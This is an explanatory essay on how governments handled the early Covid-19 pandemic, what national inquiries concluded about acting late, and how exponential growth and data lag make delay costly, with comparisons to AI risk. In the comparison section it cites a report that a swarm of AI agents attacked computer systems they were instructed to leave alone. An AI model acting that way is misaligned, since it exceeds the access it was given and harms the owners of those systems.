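# Lessons from early pandemic policy for acting on fast-moving AI risks

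## Early 2020 and why it is compared with AI

The early response to Covid-19 means the decisions governments took, or put off, between the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan, China, at the end of December 2019 and the stay-at-home orders of March 2020. For most of those twelve weeks, ministers did not know how many people had the virus, and by March the number was doubling every few days. The measures that could stop it included closing schools and confining people to their homes. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have been interested in the episode ever since, because they see AI as another problem that grows quickly while evidence about it lags. Others see the same months as a warning against panic.

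### From Wuhan to lockdown

On 31 December 2019, the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, noticed a statement by the Wuhan health authority about cases of "viral pneumonia". The chronology that WHO (2020) later published shows how incomplete the evidence was in January. Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus by 9 January. On 14 January, with 41 cases confirmed, WHO relayed their preliminary finding of "no clear evidence" that the virus passed between people, but told the press the same day that limited spread between people was certainly possible. A week later, WHO's regional office was certain that at least some was occurring.

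On 22 and 23 January, a committee of 15 independent experts met to advise WHO on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm. The committee was evenly divided. Several members thought they had too little information for a decision that allowed no intermediate level of warning. The committee met again on 30 January and advised declaring the emergency, which WHO's Director-General did that day. At that point there were 98 cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China.

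WHO's Director-General told governments on 4 February that they had a "window of opportunity". On 24 February a joint mission of Chinese and international experts, which had visited Wuhan and other cities, warned that much of the world was not ready to do what China had done. By then the virus had appeared in northern Italy, where Europe's first large outbreak led the authorities to seal off infected towns and shut schools. WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, and two days later the Director-General called Europe its epicentre.

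The United Kingdom's response is unusually easy to follow because a public inquiry has released many of the government's internal papers. Ministers took their scientific advice mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel of academics and government experts. It first met on 22 January, according to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the same day WHO's committee first failed to agree. In March the advisers estimated how far the UK's epidemic was behind Italy's. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, at first put the gap at about four weeks, which was in line with SAGE's meeting of 10 March, according to HuffPost UK's *The UK Was Never Four Weeks Behind Italy*. A week later the UK had 1,950 confirmed cases and the consensus had moved to between two and four weeks, as SAGE papers released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) show.

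On 16 March the government advised people with symptoms to isolate themselves, their households to quarantine, and everyone to keep their distance from others. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* sets out the sequence in which the government closed schools, pubs and gyms over the following days. On 23 March the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, ordered the country to stay at home in a televised address.

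### Infections, doubling and delay

Many people who catch the virus never notice, so confirmed cases, the infections found by a test, are only part of the total. In March 2020 they were a small part of it. On 3 March British officials assumed that about a third of infected people had no symptoms, in a briefing now public as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Current understanding of COVID-19 compared with NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions* (2024).

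Epidemiologists describe the spread with the reproduction number, or R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. On 23 March SAGE put R at 2.6 to 2.8, according to *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020). At that rate ten infected people pass the virus to about 27 others, and those 27 to about 73. R depends on behaviour as well as on the virus, since people who meet fewer others infect fewer others. The advisers hoped enough people would stay apart to bring R below 1.

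R does not measure how long each round of infection takes, so gauging the speed of spread requires the doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. England's Chief Medical Officer used it to estimate when London would run out of intensive-care beds, in a paper for the Prime Minister on 18 March that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) cites. London had 800 of these beds. Covid-19 patients occupied just over 100 of them, and their number was doubling every five to six days. Three doublings would turn 100 patients into 800, so he expected the beds to run out in 15 days even if all of them went to Covid-19 patients. Five days later SAGE revised the doubling time for intensive-care patients to three or four days, which would shorten three doublings to nine to twelve days.

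Exponential growth is easy to misread early on. As HuffPost UK explains, it is proportional to current size, so a small outbreak adds few cases a day and looks manageable. The disagreement about Italy was also larger than it sounds, because if cases double every five days, a country two weeks behind Italy has about seven times as many infections as it would have four weeks behind.

Officials also saw the epidemic late because of reporting lag, the time between an event, such as an infection, and its appearance in the data that decision-makers see. An infected person had to fall ill and get a test, a laboratory had to return the result, and somebody had to pass it on. On 13 March SAGE concluded that the UK had more cases than it had thought, because the data reaching its modellers were five to seven days old, according to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020). On the same day the UK stopped testing in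 the community to speed up tests for hospital patients, health workers and suspected clusters. This was a defensible use of scarce tests, but it gave advisers even less information about infections outside hospital.

The lag also hides the effect of government measures. The forecast *UK predictions for SAGE* assumed that school closures would take at least seven days to show up in the figures. When Johnson announced the stay-at-home order, SAGE still could not tell how much the previous Monday's advice had achieved.

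With no vaccine or proven drug, governments had to rely on other measures against infection, called non-pharmaceutical interventions. These range from asking someone with a cough to stay at home to closing every school in the country. When SAGE compared several of them on 5 March, it expected school closures to do less than the other options and thought restrictions would probably have to last at least 12 weeks, according to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020). A lockdown, the most severe of these measures, is a mandatory and general stay-at-home order. By that definition, the UK lockdown began on 23 March, not on 16 March, when the government only gave advice.

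### Risk and deep uncertainty

Under ordinary risk, people do not know the outcome but do know the probabilities, so they can work out what a precaution is worth. An insurer who covers a hundred thousand houses against fire, for example, cannot tell which of them will burn but has a good idea how many will. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know the probabilities, or cannot agree on them or even on the right model of the situation. Multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would cause is then little help, because each side has its own estimate of the chance.

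Ministers in March 2020 were somewhere between the two. SAGE's range for R was 2.6 to 2.8, while *UK predictions for SAGE* contained an estimate of about 4.5. It also had infections doubling in under three days, whereas modellers at Imperial College London had assumed nearly six days for an epidemic that nobody tried to slow. These differences were large, but they were mostly about which numbers to put into equations that epidemiologists shared, and a few more weeks of data could narrow them.

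AI looks like the harder case. Honigsbaum (2026) reports in *Regulate or die!* that expert estimates of the probability that a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity range from 1 to 50 percent. There are no past cases from which to calculate this probability. Such a wide range suggests that the experts start from different models, and it is not obvious what observation would lead them to agree.

### What a public inquiry can establish

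Much of the detail about British decisions comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Governments set up and fund public inquiries in response to public concern about an event, and an independent chair leads them, according to a BBC explainer. Johnson set this inquiry's terms of reference, and its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, divided the work into ten modules. The hearings ran from June 2023 to March 2026, and the first findings appeared in July 2024, according to the government's page for the inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024). NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that 166 witnesses gave evidence in person for the report on how ministers made their central decisions.

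An inquiry of this kind is best at establishing who knew what, and when, because it can compare the minutes of a meeting with private messages from the same afternoon and question the people who were in the room. It also judges their decisions. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett asks whether decisions were reasonable and based on the best information available at the time. She accepts that ministers at first had neither good data nor a full understanding of the epidemic, but she still concludes that the four governments of the UK did "too little, too late".

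An inquiry's findings are less certain when they concern what would have happened under a different decision. No document records the deaths that an earlier lockdown would have prevented, so the chair has to rely on a model's counterfactual estimate, which depends on the model's assumptions. The inquiry also cannot put its own recommendations into effect. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* explains that the inquiry monitors whether others carry them out. Ministers decide when to reply, and the UK Government (2026) published its response to the November 2025 report on 25 March 2026.

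### The comparison with AI

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew the comparison in 2020. It reached a mass audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening". HotAir's *Axios Insiders Are in a Panic About the Dangers AI Poses* (2026) quotes the passage in which Shumer asked readers to think back to February 2020. Shumer thought the world was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something "much, much bigger than Covid". PJ Media's *Stop Downplaying the Threat of AI to Our Jobs and Society* (2026) reports that the essay had 56 million views in less than 36 hours. The views reflect how many people recognised the feeling, but they are not evidence that Shumer is right.

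The obvious resemblance between AI and the early pandemic is fast growth. *A personal letter on transformative AI* also predicts that people will look back on the present as they now look back on February 2020. It describes how progress overtook the cautious predictions about AI that its writer had been making for a couple of years. People misjudge exponential growth in just this way, but a series of low predictions does not prove that the growth is exponential.

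Early evidence is thin in both cases. On 23 January 2020, half of WHO's committee was not ready to call the outbreak an emergency. AI's closest equivalent to early cases is a series of incidents like the one Honigsbaum describes, in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that they had instructions to leave alone. This could be the first sign of something much worse, or a fault that engineers will fix. Governments then face what AI policy researchers call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence while exposed to harm.

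The dilemma is harder because the measures themselves do harm. In Hallett's account, lockdowns saved lives but also delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, widened inequalities and interrupted childhoods. Holding back AI would have drawbacks too. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for regulation in a September 2026 open letter that also held out the prospect of curing most major diseases with AI.

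Institutions are another point of comparison. VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, accuses the White House, Congress and the leading AI companies of letting the technology grow with "no serious effort to control it". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, surveys governments around the world and finds them mostly debating, drafting and waiting. The early pandemic suggests some caution in blaming slowness, though. Hallett records that the British Parliament passed its emergency Coronavirus Act in three sitting days in March 2020. Ministers had already lost more time than that in recognising the emergency.

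Not everyone who makes the comparison concludes that governments should hurry. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, find it encouraging. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they count infectious disease among the global risks that the world has already learned to govern. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, uses the comparison against the people who usually make it, and warns that rushed regulation is bad regulation. Lind bases this on the claim that there is no single AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence, and that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with each. If that is right, an important part of the comparison fails, because in 2020 every government was fighting the same virus.

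Neely (2026), in *Pandemic-preparedness analogy for AI governance*, a short piece by an adviser to companies on AI, raises a different difficulty. An AI incident does not copy itself from person to person as a virus does, so AI may have nothing that corresponds to R, and no threshold of 1 below which the trouble dies away. Neely still keeps one lesson, that a plan is worthless unless it names the events that trigger it and the people who will then act. That advice also holds for floods and bank runs, so it does not depend on AI resembling a virus. Advice to act a week sooner because infections double every few days may not apply to AI. The relevance of each lesson from 2020 depends on whether it relies on features that AI shares or on features peculiar to a virus.

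## What national inquiries concluded about acting late

Inquiries in Britain and Sweden found that the authorities had acted too slowly. Those in Norway, Australia and New Zealand largely approved of the first restrictions, but criticised the lack of preparation or the length of some later measures. The British findings are the most detailed on what ministers could have known, and when.

### What Britain knew in February

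In the first volume of her report on central decision-making, Hallett accepts that a "watching brief" was reasonable in January, while scientists were still working out what the virus could do. Her criticism begins in mid-February, when she thinks uncertainty no longer excused inaction.

By then ministers knew that the virus spread between people and had reached more than twenty countries. WHO had declared its emergency, China had confined tens of millions of people to their homes, and Britain had confirmed its first cases on 31 January. Nobody knew how many infections the country had, what share of infected people would die, or how often people without symptoms passed the virus on. These gaps were serious, but none was a reason to think the danger was small. A government can expand its laboratories and train contact tracers before it knows the fatality rate, and it loses fairly little if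 the epidemic never arrives.

The low number of confirmed cases made waiting look safer than it was. By 27 February, British laboratories could process about 2,100 tests a day for a population of some 67 million. Officials kept most of the tests for people with symptoms who had recently been to an affected area or met a known case. People who caught the virus from a stranger in Britain usually met neither condition, so the count rarely included them and seemed to show that the virus was not spreading at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that decision-makers did not appreciate how far it was spreading undetected. The true number of cases turned out to be several times higher than they had thought.

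The inquiry's seventh report, published on 19 November 2026, covers testing, contact tracing and isolation from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). Britain had a reliable test in January 2020, Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports, but lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to keep testing widely. The shortage that ended community testing in March therefore resulted from what officials did and did not do in the weeks before.

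More tests alone would not have been enough. Hits Radio also reports the finding that people told to isolate received too little financial and practical support, and a positive test does little to slow an epidemic if the person cannot afford to miss work. De Souza (2026), writing in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* for the directors of public health who run these services locally, says poor access to real-time data made it very hard for them to monitor what the measures were achieving in their areas.

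### Assurances and the belief that there was time

Ministers might have looked harder for the missing information if they had not believed the country was ready. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) describes "misleading assurances" from the Department of Health and Social Care and a widely held view that the UK was well prepared. That view had some outside support, since the 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, placed the UK second, behind the United States.

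Part of the problem was that Britain had prepared for influenza. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, says in *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* that civil servants should have recognised sooner that the influenza plan was inadequate. It also highlights Hallett's criticism that Chris Wormald, then the health department's most senior official, did not "rectify the overenthusiastic impression" that the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, had given the Prime Minister's office of the department's ability to cope. Such an assurance is hard to check from outside the department, but Downing Street could have asked for numbers, such as how many tests laboratories could run in a day and how soon they could run ten times as many.

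A decision about emergency law shows how much time the government thought it had. On 2 March, Johnson chaired COBR, the government's emergency committee, for the first time on Covid-19. One question was whether to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an existing law that lets ministers make emergency regulations straight away. Officials advised against it, in papers that Hallett quotes. The Act required urgency, and they expected the epidemic to peak in about eight weeks, which left time to put a new bill through Parliament. They saw the Act as a tool for "no-notice crises", whereas a pandemic was "a rising tide event", and they thought using it would "signal lack of grip". COBR agreed that there was "still time to legislate".

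Exactly three weeks later, Johnson ordered the country to stay at home. Parliament was still debating the new bill, which in any case contained no specific power to impose a lockdown, so the government relied on a public health law from 1984. Hallett does not decide whether the 2004 Act would have been the better choice, and it had drawbacks, including a risk that courts would strike the regulations down. But the officials could see the danger coming, and they took this as a sign that it was not yet urgent. When infections are doubling every few days, a week matters most while the danger is visible but still small.

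Later in the year ministers made the opposite mistake by using an urgent procedure, under which regulations take effect before Parliament votes, for rules they had been considering for months. Hallett gives the example of the legal duty to self-isolate, which the government introduced this way on 27 September 2020. Faster procedures help little if the people using them cannot tell which decisions are urgent.

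### Milder if early

Hallett's most important claim about timing in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry is that earlier action could have been less strict. She thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, when there were fewer cases. By the time ministers first considered a lockdown, it was too late to avoid one. Given that, she says it should have begun a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July, according to the modelling she relies on. She rejects the criticism that the four governments were wrong to impose a lockdown at all. All four had clear advice to do so on 23 March, but she blames them for letting it become necessary.

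allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* agrees that "earlier action can be less drastic action". It points out that moderate precautions, such as hygiene and the isolation of infected people, kept essential services and even professional sport going before there were vaccines. Sport is a weak example, though, because the big leagues could afford to test their players constantly and most of the public could not get a test.

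Acting early can allow milder restrictions, even though the share of transmission that must be prevented does not depend on the number of infections. If R is 2.7, bringing it down to 1 means preventing about 63 percent of transmission, whether the country has a hundred infections or a hundred thousand. But while cases are few, contact tracers can find and isolate a good share of them, which leaves less transmission for general restrictions to prevent. Ministers can also try advice first and wait to see whether it works. Once hospitals are nearly full, ministers need infections to fall quickly and cannot spend two weeks finding out that a mild measure was too weak.

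On this reading, the milder course depended on more testing and tracing than Britain had. Earlier advice alone might have slowed the epidemic without stopping it. Hallett says only that a lockdown "might" have been unnecessary, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

There is somewhat better evidence from the autumn of 2020, when the four governments of the UK responded to the same virus with different policies. Hallett combined the investigations of the four governments in one report partly to compare them. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures. Its cases grew more gradually, and it had no nationwide lockdown that autumn. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week "firebreak" did not start until 23 October. Northern Ireland's ministers, divided along party lines, chose four weeks of restrictions when their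 advisers had wanted six. In England, the government kept to weak restrictions despite warnings and began a second lockdown on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry believes that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened that lockdown or possibly avoided it.

A comparison of the four nations is not conclusive, because they differ in population density and in how much virus they had when the autumn began. Scotland's success also did not last. Alpha, a more transmissible variant, spread late in the year, and all four governments again waited to act until infections were critical, although the inquiry considers that such a variant was entirely foreseeable.

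### The ten lessons

Hallett draws ten lessons for future emergencies under five themes, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* reproduces from the report. Governments should plan for several scenarios at once, and for both the short and long term. They need a clear strategy with objectives they can judge each decision against. Leaders should work together and explain themselves when they change their minds. Governments should also decide before a pandemic what data they will need and how to collect them.

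The remaining theme, acting quickly and decisively, has the most widely applicable lesson. When a virus can spread exponentially, governments must intervene earlier and "harder" than might seem ideal. They have to decide even when the evidence is poor, because "putting off decisions until later is in itself a decision not to intervene".

Acting "harder" is consistent with the argument that early measures can be milder, if "harder" means stricter than current case numbers appear to justify. In February 2020, with a few dozen confirmed cases, asking every household with a cough to stay at home would have looked excessive, but it would have been far milder than the order of 23 March.

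The point about deferral holds for any decision, because a minister who waits has chosen the consequences of waiting, even if nobody records the choice. Waiting can still be right. The instruction to act early and hard applies only when a problem has the potential to grow exponentially. If the problem grows slowly or stops growing by itself, a government that acts early and hard may do harm without any benefit.

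### Who took the decisions

The inquiry also asked whether the right people were making decisions. The UK Cabinet was often left out of them, and in Scotland a small group of ministers held the authority. The Welsh Cabinet was fully involved and mostly decided by consensus. In the first months, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

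More inclusive government was not faster government in the autumn of 2020. Wales had the most inclusive process and acted late, whereas Scotland concentrated power and acted quickly. Northern Ireland brought its main parties together, but their disputes stalled decisions. The case for wider participation therefore has to rest on other benefits, such as noticing who will suffer from a measure. The Institute for Government reports that the Covid Taskforce, which supported ministers in London, was closed to outside voices, so decisions became law with little challenge.

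Scientific advice also did not always reach the people making decisions. In mid-March the government set up new ministerial groups alongside COBR, and Vallance told the inquiry it was "less clear" how scientific advice reached them. Hallett records that SAGE, which officials had designed for short emergencies, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. She wants a clear reporting line from the first day of any future emergency.

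### The lost month worldwide

An international review had reached a similar conclusion about timing more than four years earlier. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's Director-General set up at the request of member states, was led by former New Zealand Prime Minister Helen Clark and former Liberian President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Panel's report, concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020, when WHO's committee first met and could not agree. The Panel was more critical of what followed the emergency declaration on 30 January. Most governments chose to wait and see, and the Panel called February 2020 a "lost month" in which many more of them could have contained the virus.

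The Panel blamed the rules as well as the people who made the decisions. It judged that the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares international health emergencies, held back rapid action. It wanted WHO to be able to publish what it knew about an outbreak without first getting a government's approval. The Panel said little about keeping public health measures in place too long. It reported in May 2021, when most of the world was still unvaccinated, and its immediate request to governments was to apply such measures more rigorously.

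The Panel therefore dates the failure about two weeks earlier than Hallett does. They disagree less than the dates suggest, because they were asking different questions. The Panel asked when governments should have begun to prepare for the virus and contain it, and the declaration of an emergency was enough warning for that. Hallett was asking when a particular government no longer had any excuse for not acting.

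### Sweden and the dispute over compulsion

Sweden's government relied mainly on advice and never ordered the population to stay at home. It imposed some binding rules, such as limits on public gatherings, and kept schools open for younger children. Sweden's Corona Commission, chaired by the judge Mats Melin, published its final report, *Sverige under pandemin*, in 2022. Its verdict was more mixed than that of lockdown critics, who often cite Sweden as proof that lockdowns were unnecessary.

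The commission found that choosing advice over compulsion was broadly correct because it let people keep more of their personal freedom than in many other countries. It was not convinced that long or repeated mandatory lockdowns are necessary in responding to a new epidemic. It also supported keeping schools open, so it had fewer restrictions to criticise for lasting too long. But it found the early response too slow and too weak. It argued that the authorities should have taken more intrusive steps in February and March 2020, including quarantining travellers returning from high-risk areas and temporarily closing some indoor venues.

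The commission also criticized the Swedish government for depending too much on the Public Health Agency, where one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible for the assessments. It thought ministers should have taken the lead from the beginning.

Hallett and Melin both wanted earlier restrictions short of a stay-at-home order, so they disagree less about the first weeks than their countries' reputations suggest. They disagree over what a government should do if these restrictions come too late or fail to work. Hallett thinks a stay-at-home order was unavoidable in Britain by 23 March, because the alternative was an unacceptable loss of life. The Swedish commission was judging a country that got through its first wave without such an order, though with many more deaths than its Nordic neighbours. Neither case proves the other wrong, because the same advice could have achieved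 less in Britain. Swedes may follow official advice more readily than other people, and many of them live alone.

### Countries that moved early

Norway closed schools and many businesses on 12 March 2020. In *Myndighetenes håndtering av koronapandemien* (2021), the country's Corona Commission approved of the decision and judged that the authorities had on the whole handled the pandemic well. But it criticized the government for failing to prepare properly for a pandemic despite knowing that one was among the most likely national crises.

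The commission also objected to how Norway made the decision. The Directorate of Health, a government agency, had formally ordered the closures, although the constitution required the government itself to make a decision of that importance. In its second report, in 2022, the commission criticized ministers for by then settling too many details themselves, and it thought the authorities had not done enough to spare children. Norway's case suggests that a quick decision can be right in substance even if the wrong body makes it.

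Australia and New Zealand moved early enough to keep the virus almost entirely out for long periods. Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's Prime Minister, announced a lockdown on 23 March 2020, the same day as Johnson, but her country had only 102 confirmed cases and no deaths. New Zealand's Royal Commission found in its Phase One report (2024) that the elimination strategy had worked and had protected the health system. Its criticisms concern the later years. Auckland's 2021 lockdown may have lasted longer than necessary, and some vaccine mandates were too broad and stayed in force too long. The commission linked these measures to a loss of trust and social cohesion. It also thought the government had remained in emergency mode, with too little capacity for long-term planning. A second phase, under the barrister Grant Illingworth, examined the disputed decisions of February 2021 to October 2022,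 including the mandates and the later lockdowns.

Australia's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Report* (2024), written by an independent panel, similarly credited early action, especially closing the international border, with buying time. The panel approved of the creation of a National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister met with state and territory leaders, but found that the leaders became less united and explained too little of the evidence behind their decisions. It thought that acting on precaution made sense when little was known, but that governments should have started weighing each measure against its costs sooner as the evidence improved. Trust had fallen so far that many Australians would probably not accept the same measures again. The panel's terms of reference excluded decisions that states made on their own, so its findings do not cover some of the most disputed restrictions.

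These findings complicate the British lesson. A government that acts early may find it hard to lift restrictions that worked, because lifting them risks the disaster they prevented. The inquiry found the reverse problem in England, where the government lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that doing so was high-risk.

### The problem of hindsight

The members of these inquiries knew how the epidemic turned out, which makes it easy to pick out the warnings that proved right and forget the rest. Hallett tries to allow for this. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes her view that, whatever politicians decided, "there was often no right answer or good outcome".

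One objection is that lockdown was barely thinkable before 2020. UnHerd (2024), in a commentary on the inquiry's first report, notes that the word "lockdown" did not appear in WHO's September 2019 guidance on non-pharmaceutical interventions. It also cites the former Chancellor George Osborne, who told the inquiry that nobody had thought such a policy possible until China adopted it. This is a good defence of the people who wrote Britain's plans before the pandemic, but a weaker one of those in charge in mid-February, since China had sealed off Wuhan on 23 January. They could still reasonably doubt that a democracy could do the same, at least until Italy did, but that doubt gave them no reason to delay tests or advice.

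According to the Institute for Government, Hallett finds that Vallance and other scientists were wrong to advise against an early lockdown. She also faults ministers, even though they were following this advice, partly because the government never gave SAGE clear objectives, which made its advice less useful. Scientists can estimate how a measure will affect infections, but they cannot decide how many deaths a minister should accept to avoid imposing it. The verdict of "too little, too late" therefore makes most sense as a judgement on both ministers and advisers.

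Comparisons with other countries help only in part. New Zealand's early lockdown shows that a democratic government could lock down when it had a hundred cases. But New Zealand's first case came a month after Britain's, so Ardern saw Italy's hospitals fill before the virus was widespread at home, while Johnson's ministers saw this with a much larger epidemic already under way.

In at least one case, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged a decision by the dangers at the time rather than by its outcome. The governments took a lighter approach to the Omicron variant in the winter of 2021. They avoided the worst because Omicron was less severe than earlier variants and vaccines gave some protection, though the UK still had over 30,000 Covid-19 deaths from November 2021 to the following June. The inquiry still criticises the decision as a risk, because the consequences would have been disastrous if the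 variant had been as severe as its predecessors or the vaccines less effective.

UnHerd (2025) argues that the inquiry's terms of reference and choice of witnesses made it predictable that it would find Britain should have locked down earlier, and accuses Hallett of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced mortality. The first charge is hard to reconcile with the findings of Sweden's commission, which heard other witnesses and was much less sympathetic to lockdowns, but also found that the authorities had acted too late. The second is more serious, because Hallett's estimate of lives lost depends on modelling. In February 2026 the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry about how it had presented that modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*. The finding that ministers were slow to prepare rests on documents and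 testimony, so it would hold even if the estimate were wrong.

### An inquiry that was late itself

The Institute for Government considers the British inquiry a slow and expensive way to learn, though it accepts that the inquiry has built a valuable public record. The inquiry used its legal powers to make the government hand over WhatsApp messages and other documents that ministers had gone to court to withhold. But its lessons came more than five years after the main decisions, when many of the people involved had moved on, and it is on course to be the most expensive inquiry in British history. Officials preparing for hearings became less willing to discuss mistakes openly, and some put off changes until they had seen the conclusions. Three more reports are due in the first half of 2027.

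Inquiries in other countries reported sooner. Sweden's commission published its first findings, on the care of older people, in December 2020 and finished by February 2022. Norway's first report appeared in April 2021, while restrictions were still in force and ministers could use it.

In the summer of 2020 the Institute called for a rapid review in Britain, ahead of a full inquiry, so that the government could learn from the spring before an expected second wave. The review could have examined why testing ran out in March and what would make the government act sooner next time, although it could not have compelled ministers to hand over their messages. The answers would have been useful by September. Ministers went into the autumn without them, and the inquiry later found that they had again acted too late.

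## How exponential growth and late data make waiting costly

The inquiries blame governments for delays of a week or two, which would hardly count as delays in most areas of policy. Simple arithmetic shows how much harm they do when infections double every few days and the data are out of date.

### What a week's delay does to infections

If new daily infections double every T days, a government that waits d days before acting faces 2^(d/T) times as many new daily infections as it would have at the start. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a one-week delay means four times as many, and a two-week delay sixteen times as many.

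The multiplier is the same whether N is ten or ten thousand, so a week's delay adds 30 daily infections in the small outbreak and 30,000 in the large one. At this speed the small outbreak grows to the size of the large one in about five weeks, and if the government is still a week behind by then, its delay also adds 30,000 infections a day.

The result depends heavily on T. Until 20 March 2020, SAGE estimated it at five to six days, which was too long. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, explain that early studies, mostly of Chinese data, had established five to seven days as the standard estimate. In confirmed cases across Europe before strong restrictions began, they found an average doubling time of just under three days. Admissions to Italian hospitals and intensive care, which depend less on who can get a test, doubled every two to three days.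 A week's delay multiplies infections by about 2.2 if they double every six days, and by five if they double every three.

Knowing R, the average number of people each infected person infects, would not have exposed a mistaken doubling time. Pellis and colleagues mention an early R estimate of 2.2, based on a doubling time of 7.4 days. The same R fits a doubling time of about 3.5 days if infected people pass the virus on sooner. A week's delay would roughly double infections at the slower rate and quadruple them at the faster one.

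### What old data hide

The calculation so far leaves out the reporting lag. Pellis and colleagues estimated that infected people took nearly five days on average to develop symptoms, and that British patients who needed hospital care took about another five to reach hospital. From 13 March, most British tests took place in hospitals. The results took several more days to reach the government's modellers, so the whole lag was roughly two weeks.

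If infections double every T days and the data describe infections from L days ago, the current number is 2^(L/T) times the number in the data. With a doubling time of 3.5 days and a lag of 14 days, it is 16 times higher, so when a minister sees 500 new infections a day on a chart, the country already has 8,000 a day.

This error adds to the undercount from infections that tests never find. If tests detect one infection in ten, the true figure in the example is 80,000. But a low detection rate distorts estimates of growth speed less. As Pellis and colleagues point out, if tests always detect the same share of infections, the count still doubles at the right rate, so officials can estimate T from a very incomplete count and use T to correct for the lag. When testing fails to keep up with the epidemic, that share falls and growth looks slower than it is.

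The lag also delays evidence of whether a measure works. Pellis and colleagues found that restrictions typically took at least nine days to show up in confirmed cases, long enough for cases to grow eightfold. After the UK advised people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for nine days. Much the same happened in Italy after schools closed nationwide on 5 March. During those days ministers cannot distinguish a measure that works from one that fails, because confirmed cases keep rising even if infections are already falling. If the measure has failed, infections will have grown about eightfold by the time ministers find out, and their next attempt will take another nine days to assess.

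On 23 March, Pellis and colleagues warned the government's modelling committee that demand for hospital beds would probably exceed the health service's capacity even if ministers acted immediately. With infections doubling every three days, doubling the number of beds would have delayed the shortage by only three days.

*Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak that begins with 100 infected people, in which a government automatically adjusts restrictions to the measured number of cases. It compares using hospital test results that are 14 days old with using rapid public test results that are two days old. The faster data cut total cases by 80 percent but lowered the average severity of restrictions by only 6.7 percent. Part of the gain came from a stronger response, since a government with recent data can react forcefully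 with less risk of overshooting.

The lag is less misleading once infections are falling, because they usually fall more slowly than they rose. If they halve every 14 days, two-week-old data show twice the true number, compared with a sixteenth of it while infections were rising. The lag becomes more dangerous again when a government lifts restrictions, because new infections can rise for days while confirmed cases are still falling.

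### What a delay adds to the restrictions

A late start also makes restrictions last longer. Suppose infections double every T days without a measure and halve every H days with it. A delay of d days allows d/T extra doublings. Each doubling takes H days to undo, so the country has to keep the measure for d × H/T more days to bring infections down to the same level.

With T at 3.5 days and H at 14, the ratio H/T is four, so starting a week late adds four weeks of restrictions and ends them five weeks later. If a lockdown is going to happen anyway, even someone who cares only about its length has a reason to want it early.

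The table shows how these costs vary with the doubling time, assuming that infections halve every 14 days under the measure.

| Doubling time | Infections after a week's delay | True infections compared with 14-day-old data | Extra time under restrictions after a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 25 times as many | 33 days |
| 3.5 days | 4 times as many | 16 times as many | 28 days |
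| 6 days | 2.2 times as many | 5 times as many | 16 days |
| 7 days | 2 times as many | 4 times as many | 14 days |

H depends on how strict the measure is. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated that R was 0.68 in the middle of England's first lockdown and 0.88 in the middle of the second, when schools stayed open. Infections halve in fewer than two rounds of transmission when R is 0.68, but take more than five when it is 0.88. A government that hopes to manage with mild measures therefore needs to keep them in place longer to make up for each week of delay, which is another reason why Hallett's milder course required an early start.

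Starting earlier also prevents more infections than continuing for longer. Suppose daily infections double every 3.5 days until they reach 10,000, when a lockdown begins, and then halve every 14 days for eight weeks. The wave totals about 240,000 infections. If the lockdown starts a week earlier, at 2,500 infections a day, and lasts just as long, daily infections are a quarter as high throughout the wave, and the country avoids about 180,000 infections.

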